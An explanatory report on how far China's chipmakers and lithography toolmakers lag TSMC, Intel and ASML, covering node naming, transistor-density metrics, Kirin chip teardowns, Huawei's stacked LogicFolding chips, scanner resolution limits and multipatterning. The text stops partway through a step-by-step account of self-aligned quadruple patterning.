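# Comparing Chinese and frontier AI chip fabrication by process node, lithography tool type and tools made per year

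## Chipmaking, lithography and the companies compared

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that holds up to billions of transistors, tiny electronic switches, wired together in layers. Factories print those layers with light, a technique called lithography, using machines that are among the most complicated products sold. One Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all of these machines. Chinese chipmakers depend on them, and Chinese toolmakers are trying to replace them. People who forecast AI progress follow both groups closely because AI runs on chips. Their forecasts often rest on how many generations of manufacturing process China's chipmakers trail the best chipmakers elsewhere, and how many lithography machines each side can build in a year. Understanding these measures requires some knowledge of how chips are made.

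### One wafer through a fab

Chips are made on wafers, which are thin, highly polished discs of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. A fabrication plant, or fab, processes the wafers, using robots to carry them from machine to machine through filtered air.

The first machine lays a thin film of material on the wafer, and the next adds a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. The wafer then enters the lithography machine, which ASML describes as essentially a projection system. Light passes through a mask, a plate that holds the pattern for one layer of the chip, and the optics shrink that pattern and focus it onto the photoresist. Each of these exposures covers only a small part of the wafer, so the machine shifts the wafer and prints the same pattern beside the last one until the wafer is full. Such a machine is usually called a scanner because a strip of light sweeps across the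 mask during each exposure.

Light changes the chemistry of the resist. In the most common type of resist, the exposed parts wash away and leave open channels, and an etching machine then cuts the pattern into the film beneath. Another machine may implant ions in the silicon to adjust how well it conducts. The remaining resist is then removed, and the process repeats for the next layer. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each has to line up with the one below to within nanometres. The accuracy of this alignment is called overlay. Going from design to mass production can take four months.

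At the end, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into rectangles of silicon called dies. A wafer may hold thousands of small dies or a few dozen large ones (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). Each die then goes onto a base that connects it to the rest of a computer. "Chip" can mean either the bare die or the finished package. The difference matters for AI chips because one package often contains two or more processor dies with stacks of memory beside them.

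Yield is the share of dies that work, and it depends heavily on die size. If defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−DA). With an illustrative D of 0.2, 82% of 1 cm² dies work, compared with 45% of 4 cm² dies and 18% of 8.5 cm² dies, which are about the largest a scanner can print. Fewer large dies also fit on a wafer, which further reduces the number of working dies.

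AI chips use large dies, and this has already shaped Chinese designs. The research institute Epoch AI reports that Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 had two processor dies of about 665 mm² each, while its successor has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, because a Taiwanese manufacturer reportedly made many of the older dies, while the newer chip relies much more on a Chinese manufacturer with a less mature process. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights describes taking apart a Huawei phone processor and finding a production-quality chip made on the newest Chinese process. TechInsights still expects low yields when the same process is used for the much larger dies of data-centre chips, so a good Chinese phone chip is rather weak evidence of a good Chinese AI chip.

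### Two kinds of scanner

Immersion DUV scanners print with deep ultraviolet light and keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns than "dry" machines can. Chipmakers can push them further by running several exposures and etches for a single layer, a technique that goes by the name of multipatterning, and in this way have used them to make chips of the 7 nm class. (Names like 7 nm and 5 nm label successive manufacturing processes. Smaller numbers are newer.)

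Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners print the finest layers of the most advanced chips, using light with about a fourteenth the wavelength of the 193 nm light used in deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. Fortune (2026) reports an industry consensus that nobody can mass-produce chips at 5 nm or beyond without EUV scanners. Export controls have kept all of ASML's EUV machines out of China.

Fabs that own EUV scanners use them for the layers with the smallest features and use DUV machines, the older type, for the rest, so even the most advanced chipmakers still buy both.

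### The toolmakers and chipmakers outside China

Apart from ASML, the only established makers of lithography machines are Nikon and Canon, both Japanese. TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025) gives ASML about 94% of the lithography market in 2024 and the other two the remaining 6%. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives ASML 98.7% of the immersion DUV market and Nikon the rest. Only ASML sells EUV machines, so for most purposes its capabilities can stand for those of all foreign toolmakers.

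ASML is largely an assembler. It makes only about 15% of an EUV scanner's parts, according to TrendForce, and has more than 5,000 suppliers, including the German firm Zeiss, the sole maker of the optics. A Chinese competitor also has to find or create substitutes for those suppliers.

Two kinds of chipmaker buy these machines. Foundries make chips that other companies design, and TSMC of Taiwan is by far the most important foundry. Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States both design and make chips. Forecasters measure China against the frontier, meaning these three companies and the processes they run in volume. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, owns no fabs and relies on TSMC.

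### The Chinese companies

SMIC, founded in 2000, is China's largest and most advanced foundry. It is small next to TSMC, with revenue of $8 billion in 2024 compared with TSMC's $122 billion in 2025. Hua Hong is another Chinese foundry. CXMT, founded in 2016, makes memory chips and has begun to produce the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the processor in an AI package.

Huawei designs the Ascend line, China's leading AI chips, which SMIC now makes for it. It lost access to TSMC in September 2020 and has since put money, engineers and orders into the domestic equipment industry. According to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, it built a huge research centre in Shanghai and recruits from TSMC and ASML. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says Huawei is also building its own fabs and working with SMIC on process technology. Huawei seems to be involved in much of China's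 chipmaking effort, though its opaque subsidiaries make it hard to establish how much.

Four Chinese toolmakers come up again and again in the reporting on scanners.

SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment) is the oldest of these companies. The state backed it from its start in 2002 to build DUV scanners, but progress has been slow. An executive at another Chinese equipment maker told Nikkei Asia about seeing an SMEE machine in a client's fab that still did not work properly after a year. However, 21世纪经济报道's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026) reports that SMEE showed models of two new scanners at a Shanghai trade fair in November 2026 and said its machines had helped process more than ten million wafers, with over 90% of key components made in China. These figures come from SMEE itself, and both scanners are dry machines, so they are not direct evidence of whether China can build an immersion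 scanner.

SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company that came out of Huawei in 2021, develops many kinds of chipmaking tools. Its Shanghai affiliate, Yuliangsheng, focuses on lithography. By September 2025, SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner designed for 28 nm production, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Tom's Hardware article *China's largest chipmaker testing first homegrown immersion DUV litho tool*.

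Aishengna is the newest and most obscure of the companies. In July 2026, Reuters identified it as the company leading production of China's first immersion scanners (Potkin, 2026). Corporate records show that it was established in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and that its two shareholders are both state-owned. It has no website. A single unnamed source told Reuters that Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The records partly support this, since they list Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same address. The two are therefore probably best treated as one effort, and adding up separate forecasts for each risks counting the same machines twice.

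### Why AI forecasters measure the gap

The computing power a chip industry supplies is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip also has about one-seventh the rated performance of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei would supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

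More immersion DUV scanners would let SMIC make more chips by processing more wafers on its existing processes, while EUV scanners would let it make better chips by packing transistors more densely. AI Futures Project therefore treats DUV and EUV as separate milestones.

Huawei's 2025 chips are not a clear measure of Chinese fabrication because they contained processor dies made by TSMC, from a stockpile Huawei built partly by smuggling. Epoch AI's model projects that Huawei will use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei's Ascend line will depend on how much Chinese fabs can produce, and TrendForce sees little room for SMIC to expand while governments restrict its imports of equipment and spare parts.

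Fabs need many other machines, but China is closer to supplying those itself. TrendForce puts China's self-sufficiency at roughly 50% to 60% in cleaning and etching equipment and close to zero in advanced lithography. Scanners would be the hardest machines for China to replace, so they are the natural ones to count.

Such a count gives an upper limit, and actual output can fall well short of it. Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is holding Huawei back in 2026, and that processor performance becomes the main constraint only from about 2028. SemiAnalysis had likewise forecast that SMIC's capacity would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips. TrendForce is more pessimistic about SMIC. If Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis are right, a few extra scanners would add little to China's supply of AI chips this year or next, but would matter more once memory is plentiful.

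### Two questions in one

How far China is behind depends on whether the comparison is between chipmakers or toolmakers. The gap measured by the most advanced process SMIC can run differs by about a decade from the gap measured by the most advanced scanner Aishengna or SMEE can build.

The most advanced chips SMIC makes in volume are 7 nm class. TSMC began making 7 nm chips in 2018 and now makes 2 nm ones, so by this rough measure SMIC is using a kind of process that TSMC introduced eight years ago. AI Futures Project compares Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype lithography tool with the machines ASML had in about 2007, a lag of eighteen years. It matches a Chinese EUV prototype, also from 2025, to demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. These pairings are judgements based on press reports about machines that few outsiders have seen, and they could be off by several years,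 but that is much less than the error needed to close the ten-year gap between the tool lag and the process lag.

China's lag in chipmaking differs from its lag in lithography because chipmakers can buy their machines abroad. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC makes its 7 nm chips with foreign tools it acquired before the export controls. Other countries also have a mismatch between the two industries. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States have frontier chipmakers but no company that sells scanners of this class, while the Netherlands has ASML but no frontier chipmaker.

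Public statements often confuse the lag in chipmaking tools with the lag in chip manufacturing. In September 2026 a senior manager at Zeiss estimated that China was about a decade and a half behind in developing the most modern chipmaking machines. The headline of *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026) turned this claim about tools into a fifteen-year lag "in der Chipfertigung" (in chip manufacturing). It is less clear which lag ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, meant. In a podcast interview that 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) summarised in November, he said China's advanced semiconductor technology was 10 to 15 years behind because it lacked EUV. That is longer than the process lag estimated above and shorter than the tool lag. ASML's chief executive had also given 10 to 15 years in 2024, so either China gained no ground in two years or the figure was never meant to be precise. Both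 men also work for companies that sell this equipment.

While the imported scanners keep running, the process lag largely determines how good a Chinese chip can be. The tool lag matters for growth, because if foreign governments cut off the remaining sales and servicing, Chinese fabs could expand only with scanners made in China. Potkin's source said Aishengna's machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's.

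## Process nodes and how to count the generations between them

Analysts measure how far SMIC's process lags TSMC's in node generations, transistors per square millimetre or years, and the three measures give different answers. A node generation is one full step in the sequence of main manufacturing processes, or nodes, which since 2018 has run 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm. Variants do not count as steps, so TSMC's N6, a refinement of its 7 nm process, belongs to the 7 nm generation.

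### Why node names measure nothing

Process names began as measurements. Into the 1990s, a 350 nm process made transistors whose gates, the parts that switch the current on and off, were about 350 nm long. Each new generation shrank lengths to about 0.7 times their old value, which halved the area of a circuit, and chipmakers reduced the number in the name to match. Later, gates and wires stopped shrinking at the same rate, and much of the improvement came from changes in the transistor's shape, but chipmakers kept multiplying the number by 0.7. In 2021 Intel renamed a version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7", which brought its labels closer to those of its rivals.

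The dimensions that matter now are pitches, the distances from one line or gate to the next identical one. On TSMC's N6, the gates repeat every 57 nm and the finest wires about every 40 nm. On Intel's newest process, 18A, the gates repeat every 50 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*. That gate pitch is 12% smaller than N6's, although the name 18A stands for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm, which would suggest lengths less than a third of those on N6.

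SMIC calls its successive advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, and analysts assign the nanometre figures. When Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor appeared in late 2025, different observers guessed that SMIC had made it on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights examined the chip and found that SMIC had used N+3, a scaled-down successor to its 7 nm-class process (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025).

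### Counting by label

The quickest way to count generations is to place each side's best volume process on the sequence of main nodes and count the steps between them. SMIC's best is N+3, in the 7 nm class. That puts it three generations behind TSMC's best, the 2 nm process N2, which TSMC says entered volume production in 2025.

Counting generations takes no laboratory work, but the result depends heavily on the label an analyst picks for SMIC's process. Calling N+3 a 5 nm process reduces the gap to two generations without any change in SMIC's equipment.

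The count also depends on which TSMC node is treated as the frontier. *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) reports that N2 brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 33% for 3 nm, 28% for 5 nm and 10% for 7 nm. *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因* (蘇, 2026) puts N2's share a quarter earlier at 3%. TSMC's total revenue for the third quarter was $46.7 billion, so 8% is over $3 billion, more than a third of SMIC's revenue for all of 2024. N2 is clearly in volume production, but most of the advanced chips TSMC sold in 2026 were 3 nm or 5 nm, and SMIC trails the 3 nm process by two generations.

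TSMC's next processes are A16, which it aims to have ready for production in 2026, and A14, due in 2028. A16 moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer and raises chip density by at most 10% over an improved N2, so it is closer to a variant of N2 than a full generation. A14 would be a full generation, and would widen the gap to four generations if SMIC were still on N+3.

### Counting by transistor density

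Density gives the comparison a physical basis. Most of the logic on a chip consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that designers lay out in rows of equal height. The Bohr metric, named after the Intel engineer Mark Bohr, takes the transistor density of two such cells and averages them with fixed weights:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND2 cell ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop ÷ its area)

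A NAND2 cell is a simple logic gate with two inputs and four transistors. A scan flip-flop is a much larger cell that stores one bit and has extra circuitry for testing. They represent the two kinds of logic on a chip: circuits that compute and circuits that hold a value until the next clock tick.

Gate pitch and cell height can give the relative density of two processes without a transistor count. Every cell is one cell height tall and a whole number of gate pitches wide, so its area is that number × gate pitch × cell height. If the cells on both processes span the same number of gate pitches, that number cancels out of the comparison, and density is proportional to 1/(gate pitch × cell height).

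SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6 both have a gate pitch of 57 nm, but the cell height is 228 nm in N+3 and 240 nm in N6. Multiplying gate pitch by cell height gives 12,996 nm² for N+3 and 13,680 nm² for N6, so the N+3 area is 5% smaller. N+3 has a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), and scaling that by the ratio of the areas (113.4 × 12,996 ÷ 13,680) gives 107.7 MTr/mm² for N6. Both densities come from *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), the first public report from SemiAnalysis's new teardown laboratory.

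By those figures, each rectangle of gate pitch × cell height holds an average of 1.474 transistors. The density of any process with similar cells, in millions of transistors per mm², is therefore about 1,474,000 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height), with both lengths in nanometres. Intel's 18A has a gate pitch of 50 nm and a cell height of 160 nm in its densest library, so the formula gives 184.2. TrendForce reports 184.21 for 18A and, in the same comparison, 236.17 for TSMC's N2. The match on 18A is good evidence that TrendForce's figures measure density the same way as the SMIC figures.

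| Process | Gate pitch × cell height (nm) | Bohr density (MTr/mm²) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 × 252 | about 93 | in volume since 2023 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 × 240 | 107.7 | in volume since 2020 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 × 228 | 113.4 | in volume since 2025 |
| SMIC N+4 | 54 × 198 | 137.8 | hypothetical |
| SMIC N+5 | 53 × 170 | 163.6 | hypothetical |
| Intel 18A, densest library | 50 × 160 | 184.2 | on sale in 2026 |
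| TSMC N2 | – | 236.2 | in volume since late 2025 |

The N+2 density is an estimate from the shortcut. The others are published figures.

N2 is thus 2.1 times as dense as N+3. How many generations that makes depends on how much density gain counts as a generation. If a generation means a doubling of density, as it did when each step shrank lengths by a factor of 0.7, SMIC is about one generation behind. TSMC's recent steps have been smaller. From N6 to N2, its density rose by a factor of 2.2 over three steps, or an average of 1.3 per step, and at that rate SMIC is 2.8 steps behind.

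The steps also vary widely in size. N5, TSMC's 5 nm process, has a density of about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, 28% above N6. TSMC puts the logic density of N3E, its mainstream 3 nm process, at roughly 1.6 times that of N5. The step from N3E to N2 added only about 15% by TSMC's own mixed measure of chip density. A Chinese foundry that moved from 7 nm to 5 nm would therefore gain much less density than one that moved from 5 nm to 3 nm, though each would have closed the gap by one generation.

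The shortcut of comparing only gate pitch and cell height is inaccurate when cells on the two processes are not equally wide. N6 is denser than TSMC's original 7 nm process, although both have the same basic pitches, because TSMC narrowed the insulating gap between neighbouring cells from two gate pitches to one. This reduced the width of a NAND2 cell from four gate pitches to three. The shortcut would miss this change and rate the two processes as equally dense. On TSMC's 3 nm processes, designers can also alternate rows of taller and shorter cells, in which case no single cell height describes the chip.

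### The two teardowns of the Kirin 9030

SMIC publishes none of these dimensions, so the figures for N+3 come from slices of a phone chip, the Kirin 9030. STEEL Team and colleagues cut the chip both across the fins (the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors) and across the gates, then imaged the slices with an electron microscope. For comparison, they did the same to a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. N6 is a sensible comparison because both processes descend from 7 nm ones, but only TSMC has had free access to Western equipment.

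All three types of processor core in the Kirin had cells 228 nm tall, and the team found only one cell library, with two fins per transistor. Foundries outside China usually offer designers at least two libraries, one for density and another for speed. SMIC reached its density through several space-saving techniques, including placing electrical contacts directly over the working part of the gate, which TSMC did not do on N6.

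The team looked at only a handful of cuts, and their measurements of the TSMC chip give some idea of the error. They found a fin pitch of 34 nm, compared with the usual 33 nm for TSMC's dense 7 nm library, and wires on one layer about 43 nm apart instead of the expected 40 nm. They attribute the wider wire spacing to sparse wiring in that part of the chip. Since N+3's lead over N6 is only 5%, it is safer to call the two equally dense than to say that SMIC has passed TSMC's older process.

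The improvement over N+2 is better supported because the chip's floor plan provides a separate check. Based on the pitches, a circuit should shrink by 18% from N+2 to N+3. The Kirin's mid-sized cores, whose design hardly changed from the previous model, shrank by about 22%, though better layout probably accounts for some of that. Blocks of one of its caches shrank by 18%.

TechInsights had examined the same processor six months earlier. It found real density gains over N+2, but judged N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the commercial 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The later figures are consistent with this, since they show N5 to be about 22% denser than N+3. A week after that first finding, however, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described the performance of N+3 as "approaching 5nm-class". The two statements do not strictly conflict,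 because the first is about dimensions and the second is about performance. But a reader who saw only the second could easily take N+3 for a 5 nm process, when it is a 7 nm-class process about a fifth of the way from N6 to N5.

Besides logic, processors devote a lot of their area to SRAM, the fast memory in their caches, which has barely shrunk at the frontier in recent generations. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that the densest SRAM cell on N+3 takes up 0.026 µm². The cell is 0.021 µm² on 18A and about 0.0175 µm² on N2. SMIC's cell is therefore about 1.5 times the size of TSMC's, a smaller gap than the 2.1 times in logic density. The SMIC figure is an extrapolation, because the cut passed through a different, larger type of memory cell.

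### Densities that do not mix

Published densities for the same process can differ by a third or more. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports TechInsights estimates of 313 MTr/mm² for N2, 238 for 18A and 231 for Samsung's SF2. The Bohr figures are much lower, at 236 for N2 and 184 for 18A, though both sets put N2 at about 30% denser than 18A. Mixing the two sets distorts comparisons. Dividing TechInsights' 313 for N2 by the Bohr figure of 113.4 for N+3 would make TSMC's process look 2.8 times as dense instead of 2.1.

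TSMC's advertised "chip density" assumes a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuitry, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year*. SRAM and analogue circuits shrink more slowly than logic, so a process change looks smaller by this measure than by logic density alone.

Huawei uses another formula for density. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, Tingbo He (2026) divides two by the gate pitch times the cell height. The two represents the pair of transistors that share each gate, so the formula counts every gate position as a working pair and ignores the gaps between cells. It gives 154 for N+3, close to the 155 that Huawei quotes for its 2025 phone chip. The Bohr formula gives 113.4 for the same silicon, so multiplying a Huawei density by 0.74 converts it to a Bohr density.

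### Counting in years

A lag in years is the time between a frontier process entering volume production and an equivalent Chinese process doing so. Choosing the equivalent is the hard part, and transistor density is the most defensible basis for the choice.

SMIC's N+3 process is as dense as TSMC's N6. TSMC brought N6 into volume production at the end of 2020, and SMIC was producing N+3 chips in volume by late 2025, a lag of five years. SMIC's earlier N+2 process, which went into Huawei's phones in 2023, matches TSMC's original 7 nm process of 2018, so the lag was also five years then. SMIC neither gained on TSMC nor fell further behind between 2023 and 2025.

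The eight-year lag given earlier is instead measured to the present day. Measured that way from N6, the lag is six years. Both figures grow by a year every year until SMIC introduces a better process, while the five-year lag at introduction does not change. Forecasters can compare lags from different reports only if they are measured the same way.

Comparing Huawei's own processors is a cruder test. In 2020, Huawei launched a phone with the Kirin 9000, a 5 nm processor made by TSMC. Its 2025 processor, made by SMIC, had still not reached the same transistor density.

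Depending on the count, SMIC is three generations, about one doubling in density, or five to six years behind. The density ratio is the figure to use for estimating how much computing hardware fits on a wafer. The lag in years is more useful for projecting when SMIC might reach a given process, if there is reason to think it will keep advancing at TSMC's old pace.

STEEL Team and colleagues sketch two further processes that SMIC could build without EUV, which they call N+4 and N+5. These are engineering estimates, not SMIC announcements. N+4 would cut the fine wires running through each cell from five to four and tighten the gate pitch to 54 nm, which Intel reached without EUV. Its density would be 137.8, the same as N5's. But at least one more wiring layer would need quadruple patterning, which adds process steps. The team expects N+4 to be harder than N+3 and to take longer.

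The move from N+2 to N+3 took two years. If the next one takes longer, N+4 would arrive in 2028 or later, at least eight years after N5. The lag would then have grown from five years to at least eight, but the gap in node labels would be unchanged, since SMIC would have moved from 7 nm to 5 nm while TSMC moved from N2 to A14.

N+5 would require SMIC to move power wiring to the back of the wafer, which means thinning the wafer and aligning patterns on both sides. Its density would be 163.6, the same as the faster, less dense of 18A's two libraries, but it would cost much more.

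### A tighter pitch than Intel's

The finest wires on N+3, a Chinese 7 nm-class process, repeat every 32.5 nm. On the Panther Lake processors that Intel makes on 18A, one of the most advanced processes in the world, they repeat every 36 nm. N+3 is about 10% finer by this one measurement, and the comparison drew headlines in June 2026.

The pitch of these metal wires indicates very little about density, because they only make connections inside a cell. SMIC's pitch is 19% smaller than N6's, but SMIC used most of the space to fit five wires into each cell instead of four, so the cell is only 5% shorter. Intel chose to relax its pitch. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* explains that 18A supports 32 nm, but its power wires run along the back of the wafer, which leaves more room on the front for signals.

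On the Bohr metric, 18A's densest library is 62% denser than N+3. (The same gap appears in headlines as "38%" because N+3 is 38% less dense than 18A.) The 62% figure slightly overstates the density advantage of Panther Lake, the Intel chip people can buy, which relies heavily on the faster library with 180 nm tall cells. The shortcut gives that library a density of 164, or 44% more than N+3.

Panther Lake has a much higher transistor density than Huawei's chip. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* mistook the 10% finer pitch for 10% higher density than Panther Lake, and inferred that SMIC was approaching 3 nm to 5 nm technology.

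### Similar density, much lower efficiency

Two processes with equal density can still differ in transistor speed and power consumption. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phone processors from three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 W, while Apple's current low-power core delivers 20% more integer performance on 1 W, making Apple's core more than five times as efficient.

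The fivefold gap combines SMIC's lag, TSMC's later progress and the difference between two design teams, since Apple designs excellent cores and has them made on newer TSMC nodes. Apple's M1 of 2020, made on TSMC's 5 nm process, is a better match. Its fast core is 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power, 4.5 W. Most of that lead comes from doing 35% more work per clock cycle, which is largely a matter of design, and the rest comes from a clock speed about 16% higher. A core that does more per cycle would normally need more power at a given clock speed, so Apple's higher clock speed at equal power probably reflects better transistors.

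Separating the effects of chip design and process would require measuring the same core design on both N+3 and N6. The teardown supports the claim that N+3 chips are inefficient by current standards, but it compared the two processes' structures in detail and not their power consumption, so it leaves open how far N+3 itself falls short of N6 in efficiency. This gap matters for AI forecasts because power is a large part of the cost of running a data centre. A density ratio of 2.1 leaves out power and may considerably understate TSMC's advantage.

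### Stacked chips

In May 2026 Huawei announced a method called LogicFolding and a 2031 target of transistor density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process, according to Caixin Global (2026). Fortune discussed what it would mean for Huawei to make "1.4nm semiconductors" in large quantities without EUV. Huawei plans to reach the equivalent density by stacking layers of transistors and counting all of them against the area of one layer, rather than by printing finer features.

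LogicFolding splits circuits between two dies and bonds them face to face, with copper connections 1.5 micrometres apart. Signals can then take a short path between the dies instead of a longer one across the chip. Shorter wires waste less power and allow a higher clock speed. The first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in September 2026. TechNode (2026) reports that Huawei gives its density as 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million for the previous generation.

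Huawei's figure of 238 covers two layers of transistors, or 119 per layer, which is less than the 155 of its older flat chip. TechInsights' estimate for Intel's 18A is also 238, but the two figures aren't comparable. By Huawei's own formula, 18A scores 250 and N2 about 320, each with a single layer.

A teardown by the video channel Geekerwan helps to explain the drop. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the upper die holds most of the computing circuits and is made on N+3, while the lower die holds cache and input-output circuits and is made on the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes they used. About 80,000 vertical connections pass through the lower die and take up roughly 8% of its usable area. The design resembles AMD's practice of bonding extra cache to a processor, but Huawei's connections are far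 denser and each major block spans both dies. The paper by He describes this first version as conservative and says that Huawei folded only selected critical paths.

Frontier companies can stack chips too, and they start from denser layers, so stacking does not close the process gap. STEEL Team and colleagues applied Huawei's way of counting to AMD's MI450X, an AI chip that stacks an N2 die on a 3 nm one, and got 460 MTr/mm² for 2026. Huawei's roadmap reaches 295 MTr/mm² in 2031 on the same basis.

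The performance gains may still be real. He reports 41% better power efficiency for the main processor cores and a clock speed of 3.1 GHz, up from 2.75 GHz, with no change in the underlying process. These are Huawei's own measurements on a phone chip. Chu (2026) reports in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* that, so far, only the most expensive of the three main Mate 90 phones has the stacked processor. Huawei does not expect to bring LogicFolding to its AI chips until the Ascend 990, around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*.

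Stacking also uses more silicon. At Huawei's stated densities, a folded chip has 65% of the footprint of a flat chip with the same number of transistors, but it needs two dies of that size, which together take up 130% of the flat chip's area. SMIC would have to process about 30% more wafer area to make the same number of transistors, and its scanners would have to print that extra area.

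## What each type of lithography tool can print

In a single exposure, an immersion scanner can't print lines that repeat more often than about every 76 nm. The finest wires on SMIC's N+3 process repeat every 32.5 nm, so SMIC used multipatterning to make them. Multipatterning can replace EUV on many layers, but it adds masks, slows production and lowers yield.

### The resolution formula

The finest regular pattern a scanner can print in one exposure is given by

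half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

The half-pitch, which toolmakers call the resolution, is the width of one line when lines and gaps are equally wide. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and a wider cone captures finer detail. The factor k₁ covers everything else that affects the image, such as the angle at which light strikes the mask and the chemistry of the resist. Engineers can use optics and software to lower k₁, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

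That limit comes from diffraction. A mask of fine parallel lines splits light into beams, and the finer the lines, the wider the angle between the beams. The lens has to collect at least two neighbouring beams, because the spacing of the lines appears in the image only when two beams interfere. The lines are the finest the lens can print when the two beams enter at its opposite edges, which corresponds to k₁ = 0.25.

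Immersion DUV uses a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35. The NA cannot exceed 1 in air. Water raises that limit to 1.44, but *Optical lithography with and without NGL for single-digit nanometer nodes* (2015) advised against going beyond 1.35 because the lens would be extremely expensive and might keep less of the image in focus. At k₁ = 0.25, the half-pitch would be 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm, and the pitch would be 71.5 nm.

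Production falls a little short of this. The 2015 paper put the lowest practical k₁ at 0.28, which gives a half-pitch of 40 nm and a pitch of 80 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* lists a resolution of 40 nm with light from four directions and 38 nm with light from two, which suits layers whose lines all run the same way. The smallest pitch that one immersion exposure can print is therefore 76 to 80 nm. When ASML (2008) launched its first 38 nm scanner, it called this resolution the limit of single-patterning lithography, and its current immersion machines have the same resolution.

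| Scanner type | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.25 (nm) | Rated half-pitch (nm) | Rated pitch (nm) | Implied k₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 35.7 | 38 | 76 | 0.27 |
| Low-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10.2 | 13 | 26 | 0.32 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 6.1 | 8 | 16 | 0.33 |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than DUV light, but a low-NA EUV scanner prints lines only about three times finer. This is mostly because EUV scanners have to use mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses and water, and their NA is only a quarter as large.

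The EUV ratings are also harder to reach in practice. *Optical lithography with and without NGL for single-digit nanometer nodes* judged that imaging with EUV at a k₁ of 0.4 was as difficult as imaging with immersion at 0.28. That would put EUV's practical half-pitch at about 16 nm, or a pitch of 32 nm, which is almost exactly the pitch of N+3's finest wires. The estimate is eleven years old and EUV has improved since, but chipmakers still use several EUV exposures for some layers. SemiAnalysis describes a metal layer for which Intel replaced a process of more than 40 steps, including three low-NA exposures, with one high-NA exposure. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*, high-NA scanners can print features 1.7 times smaller than low-NA ones in a single exposure, which matches the ratio of their numerical apertures, 0.55 to 0.33.

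### From one line to four

The most obvious way past the limit is to split a dense pattern between two masks. The scanner prints every other line, an etcher cuts those lines into a hard layer on the wafer, and the scanner then prints the remaining lines in the gaps. This method is called litho-etch, litho-etch. Derbyshire, a trade journalist, describes it as the easiest double-patterning scheme to explain, but the scanner must align the two sets of lines extremely precisely. If the second set lands 2 nm to one side, every gap is 2 nm too wide or too narrow.

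Chipmakers avoid that problem on the finest lines with self-aligned double patterning, or SADP. The scanner prints only one set of lines, and a thin film grown on their sides sets the position of the new ones. Self-aligned quadruple patterning, SAQP, doubles the lines twice. STEEL Team and colleagues think SMIC used SAQP for the fins on N+3, in roughly this sequence:

1. The scanner prints parallel lines with a pitch of 128 nm, and an etcher transfers them to a sacrificial layer. These temporary lines are called mandrels.
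2. A deposition machine coats the wafer with an even film, which covers the tops and sides of the mandrels and the floor between them.
3. An etcher cuts straight down. It clears the film from the tops and the floor but leaves a thin wall, or spacer, on each side of every mandrel.
4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Two spacers now stand where there was one mandrel, so the pitch is 64 nm.
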